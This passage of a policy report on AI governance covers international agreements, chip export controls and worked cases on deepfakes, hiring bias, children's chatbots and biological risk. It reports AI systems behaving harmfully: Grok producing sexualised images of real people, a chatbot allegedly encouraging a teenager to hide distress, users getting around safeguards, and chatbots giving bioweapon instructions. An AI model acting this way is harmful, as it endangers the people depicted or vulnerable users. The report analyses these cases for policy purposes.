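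The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They will share information about serious incidents and consider whether they need a new mechanism for doing so. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

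Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from cooperation on three of these subjects: evaluations, incidents and risk management. The Paris Call therefore concentrates on suitable subjects, but its commitments are loose. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledge the danger that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but they promise no particular remedy. The signatories also list verification as an urgent priority but do not say who would check that they keep their own promises.

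Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Their absence matters more for preventing the release of a dangerous model than for sharing test methods. Each additional participant makes sharing more useful, but a single developer outside the group could release a dangerous model and cause the harm.

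#### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

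Autonomous weapons are a reasonable subject for a treaty, because a country that gives them up gains little if its enemies keep them. Compliance would be difficult to verify, though. An inspector may be unable to tell by examining a drone whether a person must approve its attacks, since a software update could change that overnight. States could more easily check a ban on a physically distinctive weapon, or investigate after an attack whether a commander had followed the rules.

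#### The British and United Nations proposals

Two proposals would involve more of the world. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20's advantage is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

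António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, has asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The United Nations can give a voice to countries that have no frontier developers but will still suffer from accidents. It could also help governments that lack expertise. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes large differences in AI capability among developing countries, so one training programme would not suit them all.

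Neither proposal has to produce a single organisation in charge of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many people expected overlapping institutions with different jobs. Similarly, Barrett recommends separate climate agreements for different gases and industries, so that each can have the enforcement that suits it. Countries could agree on AI incident reports soon, without first settling the much harder question of limits on training.

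### Export controls as the alternative

A government that cannot reach an agreement with a rival may instead restrict what the rival can buy. The United States began its main controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 to limit China's ability to develop AI with military uses. Such controls work best when allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment adopt similar rules, because otherwise the rival can buy elsewhere.

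The controls have had gaps. NVIDIA responded to the 2022 rules by designing a chip called the H800, which communicated with other chips more slowly and was therefore legal to sell to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The United States closed this gap in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many H800s. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

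Smuggling is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from scattered evidence. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Together, 140,000 chips of the kind in the training example could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in about three weeks, but smuggled chips probably go to many separate buyers, which makes a run of that size harder to organise.

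Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chip controls do not prevent this, although American developers can close the accounts of customers they catch doing it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

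The best Chinese models in late 2026 were some months behind the best American ones, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. This is good evidence that the controls were a real obstacle. The controls have also given China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, which could make future controls less effective.

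A government can relax unilateral controls as quickly as it introduces them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. A rival has little reason to offer concessions for access it may get anyway, or that a later president may withdraw.

China has proposed its own export controls in a draft of October 16, 2026, which covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would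 simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

The Chinese commerce ministry said that one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. Even with perfect compliance, though, the draft would do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and foreign criminals could still use a hosted model if its safeguards failed. The draft is better suited to keeping unpublished technology from competitors.

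### The dispute over a treaty on frontier AI

The case for a treaty starts from the weakest-link problem. If one country allows a developer to train a model that escapes control or helps someone make a weapon, people everywhere are in danger, however strict their own laws. Governments also fear that slowing AI development alone would let a rival overtake them. A treaty could let them slow down together, provided each could check what the others were doing.

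Supporters also have a good argument for acting early. Few countries can train a frontier model today, and the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. If each state independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, an agreement between two states has a 90 per cent chance of full compliance, compared with 60 per cent for ten. If training becomes cheaper, more states will have to join and more of them could cheat.

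Opponents reply that the necessary conditions do not exist. Governments would give up much more than they did when they renounced chemical weapons. Inspectors have no proven way to monitor training without exposing secrets. The United States and China have not joined even the non-binding Paris Call, and each uses export controls to protect its position. Without the necessary conditions, a treaty might have obligations so weak that, as with Kyoto, full compliance would hardly reduce the harm.

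Technical progress can make a fixed limit on computing power ineffective. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 calculations with one-eighth as many. A treaty would therefore need a way to lower its limits without a new round of ratification. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only networks of separate institutions can keep up with AI's pace. Networks can share tests and warnings quickly, but they cannot stop a government that is determined to continue.

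The opponents' objections are right about a comprehensive treaty in 2026 but weaker against preparing for one, because political attitudes could change quickly after a serious accident, while verification equipment takes years to design and install. Reports on large training runs would help a national regulator even if no treaty followed. The United States and China could begin with a narrower arrangement, such as a confidential channel for warning each other when a model escapes control. Each would have some reason to use it honestly, since an escaped model could damage both countries.

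## Worked cases: deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots used by children

The harms from deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots mostly happen within reach of one country's courts, so a treaty would add little. The choice is mainly between technical design, voluntary practice and domestic regulation. Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated pictures, videos or recordings of real people, need two separate decisions, because a fake sexual image and a fake campaign video do different kinds of damage. The seven questions for describing a harm produce four different profiles:

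| Question | Intimate images without consent | Deceptive election media | Biased hiring software | Chatbots that harm children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Partly, by removing copies | Not after the vote | Often, by reconsidering the applicant | Not a death |
| Is there time to respond? | Hours | Very little before a vote | Yes, if someone collects the data | Sometimes, over weeks of conversation |
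| Is it recognisable without context? | Yes, except for consent | No | No, only across many applicants | Often, from what the child writes |
| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | The person making the image, or the generator's provider | The person posting it | The employer and the software's vendor | The chatbot's operator |
| Can outsiders see compliance? | Mostly | Mostly | Hardly | Partly, by testing |
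| Can a court make the wrongdoer pay? | Platforms yes, anonymous users often not | It varies | Usually | Large companies yes, small ones perhaps not |
| Would it remain if the system worked perfectly? | Yes | Yes | Less of it | Some, such as dependence |

### Intimate images made without consent

A fake nude picture can humiliate the person it shows, whether its maker meant it as revenge or as a joke. The only important fact a platform can't get from the picture is whether that person consented, and the person can supply it. A law can therefore let victims identify the images, which leaves moderators fairly little to interpret.

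This helps explain why such laws have spread widely. Nearly every American state has banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. President Trump signed a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in May 2025.

#### Who enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), as passed by the U.S. Congress, divides enforcement between federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The Congressional Research Service describes the same division. Curl and Rozenshtein write that the act also creates a private right of action, meaning that victims can sue the people who produce or share the images, but the text contains no such right. The confusion may come from a 2022 law that does let victims sue over intimate images, because the 2025 act borrows that law's definition of such images.

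Prosecutors enforce a ban on knowingly publishing an intimate image, real or fake, of an identifiable person without that person's consent. For a fake image of an adult, they must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Courts must order offenders to pay restitution, but a victim receives it only if prosecutors take the case and win.

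A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC began enforcing these duties in May 2026 (FTC, 2026), and Newsroom America reports that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

The act would leave gaps even if everyone complied with it fully. Making a fake image is not an offence under the act, so the company that runs the generator has no duty until someone publishes the result. A fake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. The definition the act borrows covers nudity and sexual acts, but not a picture that puts a stranger in a bikini.

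The act may also lead platforms to remove too much. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that the harm is serious but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The act's text supports part of this criticism. Platforms risk a penalty if they keep an unlawful image but are safe from lawsuits if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The act also sets no penalty for false requests. A platform's safest policy is therefore to remove whatever anyone reports. Congress could reduce the problem, without weakening protection for real victims, by penalising knowingly false requests.

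#### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot developed by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of the images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not see the users' requests, so the total may include images of consenting or imaginary adults.

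On January 9, 2026, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general announced another investigation on January 14. The same day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok over the following weeks could still get sexualised images, even after telling it that the people had not consented.

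So much pressure arrived in one week that we cannot tell from the timing which part mattered most. But the company could have added the restriction before the launch, and did so only after governments had blocked the product or begun formal investigations. The TAKE IT DOWN Act probably contributed little, because its removal duty was still four months away and many of the pictures showed people in swimwear.

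Minnesota then targeted the making of the images. Its ban on "nudification" technology passed in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) describes the ban as the first in the country. xAI sued days before the law took effect on August 1. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in the state by the time a judge ruled in September.

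xAI's complaint, which MPR News (2026) quotes, accepts that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nude images of others without consent. It argues that the law also bans satire, and includes pictures of President Trump in scant clothing to make the point. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, dislikes both the company and the technology but agrees that the law is far too broad. The judge refused to suspend it, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office explains in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, so the law may still fail.

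Domestic regulation should be the main response to nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. A company that controls its image generator, as Grok's owner does, could prevent most of the harm from it through design. But some apps are built to make these images, and people can run open-weight models that refuse nothing. Removal duties and prosecution still reduce the harm in those cases. Regulation should also place a duty on companies that offer image generators. A legal definition based on consent and sexual content would survive a legal challenge more easily than one that covers every revealing picture.

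### Deceptive election media

A fabricated video of a candidate may be satire or deception, depending on its context. Deciding which is harder than establishing that a deepfake victim did not consent, because the victim can simply say so. The candidate is a particularly poor judge because candidates have an obvious reason to want hostile material removed.

More than half of American states restrict deceptive AI-made campaign media or require disclaimers on it. In detailed rulings, federal district courts struck down California's AB 2839 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, E.D. Cal. 2025) and Hawaii's Act 191 (*Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, D. Haw. 2026). The challengers were satirists, including Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign video.

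Both laws restricted speech because of its subject, so the courts applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free speech law. Under this test, the state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The courts agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that the laws restricted far more speech than necessary.

Hawaii's law shows how hard it is to define the harm. During an election season, it prohibited people from distributing realistic fakes with "reckless disregard" for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Unlike defamation, it required no actual harm. It covered anything made with "digital technology", and the state's lawyers conceded that it could apply to a private message that only one person saw. A speaker could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but the California judge had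 already observed that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". On an image with text, Hawaii required the disclaimer to be at least as large as the largest lettering.

The courts also thought that states had better options. The Hawaii judge suggested correcting false claims publicly, teaching people to recognise fakes, and using existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The state's expert objected that convincing deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work. An expert for the satirists replied that written misinformation spreads quickly too, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. The objection is serious for a fake that appears two days before a vote, when education cannot help either. But Hawaii had to prove that the alternatives were inadequate, and it offered no evidence that its existing laws were insufficient.

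A dispute in Montana illustrates the same difficulty. The state bans AI-made content meant to deceive voters within 60 days of an election. A former state senator sent mailers showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The day before a hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss three complaints about them, according to the senator's lawyers in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). By then the senator's group had already had to go to court, and in September a federal judge ruled in its favour, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

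California's AB 2655 was struck down for a reason other than context. It worked much like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requiring large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported. The judge in Kohls's case also struck down this law (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025), because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post (The Washington Times, 2025). A state cannot impose a removal duty that conflicts with Section 230, but Congress can, because Section 230 is its own earlier law. California has appealed, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's updated case history, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

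Courts have not blocked every election law. Minnesota's 2023 ban remained in force after an appeals court ruled in February 2026 that a challenger had waited too long by taking 16 months to ask for its suspension (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). xAI lost its request partly for the same reason, so neither Minnesota ruling establishes that the law in question is constitutional.

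The United States should rely mainly on voluntary practice, with platforms labelling doubtful material and campaigns and news organisations correcting it quickly. This verdict is weak because platforms gain little from doing this well and nobody can make them do it. Narrow laws should support voluntary practice where the facts are easy to check. Hawaii, for example, already bans knowingly false information about when and where to vote, however it is made. Countries that give political speech less legal protection could reasonably go further.

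### Hiring software

Employers use software to rank applicants, score video interviews and reject people before a recruiter reads their applications. Applicants seldom discover when the software is biased against them, and an employer with the data to detect bias may prefer not to look, so voluntary measures are unlikely to be enough. Technical design can help, but someone first has to decide what a fair result would be.

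#### Why fairness measures conflict

Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and that 500 people in group A and 300 in group B are qualified. The software makes the following recommendations:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants recommended | 500 | 300 |
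| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Share of unqualified applicants recommended | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 50 per cent | 30 per cent |

The software looks fair on the second and third rows. A recommendation means the same thing for either group, and a qualified person has the same chance of getting one. But an unqualified person in group A is more than twice as likely to get an undeserved interview as one in group B. This is unavoidable. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the measures are tied together. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, v the share of its recommendations that are correct, and t the share of its qualified members who are recommended, then the share of its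 unqualified members who are recommended is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, the result also differs, unless every recommendation is correct or the software recommends no qualified applicants.

The last row also conflicts with a rule of thumb American regulators have long used, that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. To reach 0.8 without recommending fewer people from group A, the software would have to recommend 400 from group B. Group B has only 300 qualified applicants, so even software that made no mistakes about who was qualified would fail the test.

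Much of the disagreement is about whether the difference between 500 and 300 is real. It may be if "qualified" means holding a licence that the job requires. If it means resembling people whom past managers promoted, the difference may just reflect those managers' prejudice, and equal selection rates become a more reasonable goal. Engineers can calculate any of these measures, but choosing one is a value judgement, which is a reason to leave the choice to a legislature or court rather than a vendor.

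#### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing the best-known law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

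Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer with no report had not necessarily broken the law, since it might not use an automated hiring tool. The city's rules also exclude tools that inform a recruiter's decision without outweighing the other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

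The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, which misdirected three-quarters of them. Relying on complaints makes little sense here because the victims cannot see the harm.

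Better enforcement would solve only part of the problem. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change a tool that does badly, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 every year and still comply. Publication might help rejected applicants sue under older discrimination laws, but that risk also gives employers a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

#### What became of Colorado's AI Act

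Colorado's 2024 act would have imposed a broader duty, requiring developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required risk management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature postponed the act until June 2026, then replaced it with the narrower law that starts in January 2027. Applicants will therefore have had no protection under either version for more than two and a half years after the original vote.

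Illinois has passed a law against discriminatory AI in hiring and California has issued regulations, but Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's.

#### The risk of going back to human judgement

Critics object that such laws may push employers back to human recruiters, who are also biased and are slower and more expensive. Bias in human recruitment is well documented. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received about 50 per cent more calls than similar CVs with typically Black names.

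Software can repeat the pattern, though. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used language models to match CVs to job descriptions and changed only the names. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of the tests and female-associated names in 11 per cent. A biased program can also affect applicants to thousands of employers at once, far more people than a biased manager hiring for one team. But anyone with access to the software can run this kind of test cheaply and then check whether a repair has worked, which is much harder with a manager.

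The objection is therefore a good argument against banning hiring software, and against rules that, like New York's, apply only when software makes the decision. The counts of published audits cannot show whether any employer abandoned its software, but an easier way to avoid the audit requirement is to keep the software and have a recruiter approve its rankings. This adds paperwork but little human judgement. Requiring large employers to measure their selection rates, whatever hiring method they use, would remove the incentive to do this and would show whether the software was better or worse than the recruiters it replaced.

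Domestic regulation should be the main response to discrimination by hiring software. It should make employers responsible for discriminatory results and let a regulator collect data without waiting for complaints. Vendors should also have to test their products, since fixing one product can help applicants wherever it is used. The regulator should state which fairness measure applies to each kind of decision.

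### Chatbots used by children

Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of their teenage children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his distress from his family, and that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around its protections.

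#### The evidence and its limits

Conversation records like these are good evidence that a safeguard failed but weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the death, because a person who is already suicidal may seek out a chatbot to talk to. The number of cases does not show that chatbots caused the deaths either. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64 per cent of American teenagers used chatbots, so one would expect roughly that share of teenagers who die by suicide to have used one even if chatbots had no effect.

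OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was some 1.2 million people. At that scale, a small change in the model's replies could help or harm many people. The estimate covers users of all ages and doesn't measure whether the conversations made them better or worse.

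Experiments have not filled the gap. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use, and none were children. Chatbots may also benefit young people. In a 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and over 90 per cent of those found it helpful. People can find bad advice helpful, but some of these users may have had nobody else to ask.

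The evidence is therefore too weak to estimate how many children chatbots have harmed, or to justify keeping all children away from them, but it does justify requiring safeguards with few downsides, such as having chatbots refuse to discuss methods of suicide with a child.

#### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates "companion" chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user. An operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images, and at least every three hours it must remind the user that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals to the state every year. Someone injured by a violation can sue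 for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The right to sue gives the law more force than New York City's hiring law, because a parent who reads a child's conversations may discover a violation. The requirements are modest. A reminder every three hours doesn't restrict what the chatbot writes in between, and a company could publish a sensible procedure that fails in long conversations. The extra duties for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, fearing it would in effect ban children from using such products.

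Checking ages would close that gap, but adults may have to give up some privacy to prove who they are. Age checks also invite lawsuits. In March 2026 an appeals court let California's separate law on children's internet safety keep its age-estimation requirement for the time being, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). The court decided only that the industry had not yet shown it was likely to win, so the ruling is mild encouragement for similar rules on chatbots.

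#### The states' lawsuits and the companies' changes

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits. No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

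Companies had already begun to change their products. About a month after the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent set quiet hours and receive a warning if the system detects acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter settings to probable minors. Character.AI, which several families had sued, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the companies, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause of these changes, but the changes came much faster than most legislation.

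There is some evidence that such changes matter. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 91 per cent of an updated model's replies met the company's standards in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent before the update. The company wrote both the test and the standards, and one reply in eleven still failed. Parental controls help only children whose parents use them, and a teenager can open an account without their parents knowing.

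State lawsuits can also produce detailed rules for one company. TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million and introduce age verification and usage limits to settle Alabama's claims that it had harmed children (Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*). A similar settlement with OpenAI could require independent tests of long conversations, which SB 243 does not. But the settlement would not bind smaller companion apps, and a teenager could easily switch to one.

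For chatbots used by children, technical design should be the main intervention, because a child's safety depends mostly on how the system replies at a dangerous moment, and the operator can recognise many of those moments and fix the system for all users. Liability can give companies that can pay damages a reason to make changes that reduce their revenue, but small operators need minimum safety requirements and inspections before anyone is hurt.

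## Worked cases: biological weapons and cyberattacks

Someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a company's computers may ask an AI model for help, and a developer may try to stop both with the same kind of safeguard. But the main intervention should differ, because a biological attack also requires physical material and laboratory work, while a cyberattack requires little more than a computer.

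### From an idea to a biological weapon

An attacker generally has to plan the weapon, obtain biological material, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. The damage then depends on how quickly doctors notice the outbreak and how well the health system responds.

| Step | Where a control could act | Main weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Safeguards on AI models | Open-weight models and published science |
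| Obtaining material | Suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders and customers | Suppliers that don't check |
| Laboratory work | Registration of laboratories and vetting of staff | Laboratories that nobody has declared |
| Release and spread | Disease monitoring, vaccines, ventilation, hospitals | Some people are already infected |

An attack fails if any of the first three steps fails. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of producing a workable plan, a 20 per cent chance of obtaining the material and a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of completing all three is

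0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1 per cent. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, so a control does not have to come early to be valuable. What matters is how far it reduces the chance at its own step, and whether the attacker can get around it.

AI can help with more than one step. If a model raised the chance of a workable plan to 75 per cent and the chance of success in the laboratory to 20 per cent, the overall chance of success would triple from 1 to 3 per cent. A supplier check that halved the chance of completing the second step would reduce the overall chance to 1.5 per cent, still above the original 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why several moderate controls may be needed together. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, also plan for occasional failures of prevention, and add detection, attribution (working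 out who was responsible), response and resilience.

### Is it a mismatch to control the models?

In 2023, researchers at MIT had students without scientific training spend an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic. From the answers, they concluded that language models would make biological weapons capable of causing one widely accessible. The press covered the exercise heavily, and reports like these contributed to proposals to stop developing language models, restrict open ones, or require registration or a licence.

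Guha and colleagues doubted that these proposals would reduce the danger. They found that chatbots added little to what Wikipedia already provides. They also asked whether open models, laboratories able to make pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials would be most numerous in 2025. If the answer was open models, governments might do better to control the laboratories and suppliers, since an inspector can visit a company that sells DNA but cannot find every copy of a downloaded model.

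They accepted that biological risks could conceivably justify some restrictions on the most advanced future models. But they pointed out that people testing chatbots had drawn attention to poor laboratory safety and other gaps. Restricting the models could make such gaps harder to discover.

#### What the tests show

Later tests have weakened the claim that models add little. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, chosen to be hard to answer with a web search. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, an April 2025 model that is now well out of date, scored 44 per cent.

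Models also help people write plans. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a serious risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did the same in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

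A good plan does not guarantee success in a laboratory, though. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Both groups could use the internet and spent eight weeks attempting tasks that required relevant skills. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

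This is the best evidence that practical skill was still a barrier in 2025. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and the models tested are now more than a year old. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that chatbots had given scientists instructions for making and using biological weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Such transcripts are evidence that safeguards failed, but they don't establish whether a novice could have followed the instructions.

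Guha and colleagues were therefore right about scarcity, but their view that AI adds little is probably wrong for current models. Safeguards on the best hosted models fit this type of harm because they keep novices from getting the most capable help. However, open-weight models are only some months behind, so these safeguards mostly delay access to that help. Governments should use the delay to strengthen controls on physical materials.

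### DNA-synthesis screening

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA online from companies that make and ship it. Some laboratories have benchtop machines that make it on site. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. The customer check matters because a match doesn't prove bad intent. Vaccine researchers, for example, need DNA from dangerous viruses.

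*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint. Screening DNA orders also burdens legitimate researchers much less than a ban would, since most orders are unrelated to dangerous organisms.

#### How well voluntary screening worked

Suppliers began screening although no law required it, and in 2009 some formed an industry group with common standards. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that screening is cheap enough for many companies to do it voluntarily. But not every company does, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

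In 2023 a team at MIT placed test orders with 38 suppliers for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Thirty-six filled the order. The test showed that voluntary screening could not reliably stop a dangerous order, even though the industry had been working on common standards for more than a decade. It did not show that an amateur could have made the virus, which would have taken much more than the DNA.

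This is partly because a supplier that screens pays for software and staff and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't, while most of the people a pandemic would kill have no dealings with either company. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole domestic market, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. Such a law would make their competitors bear the same costs. It could also favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks.

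#### When AI changed the sequences

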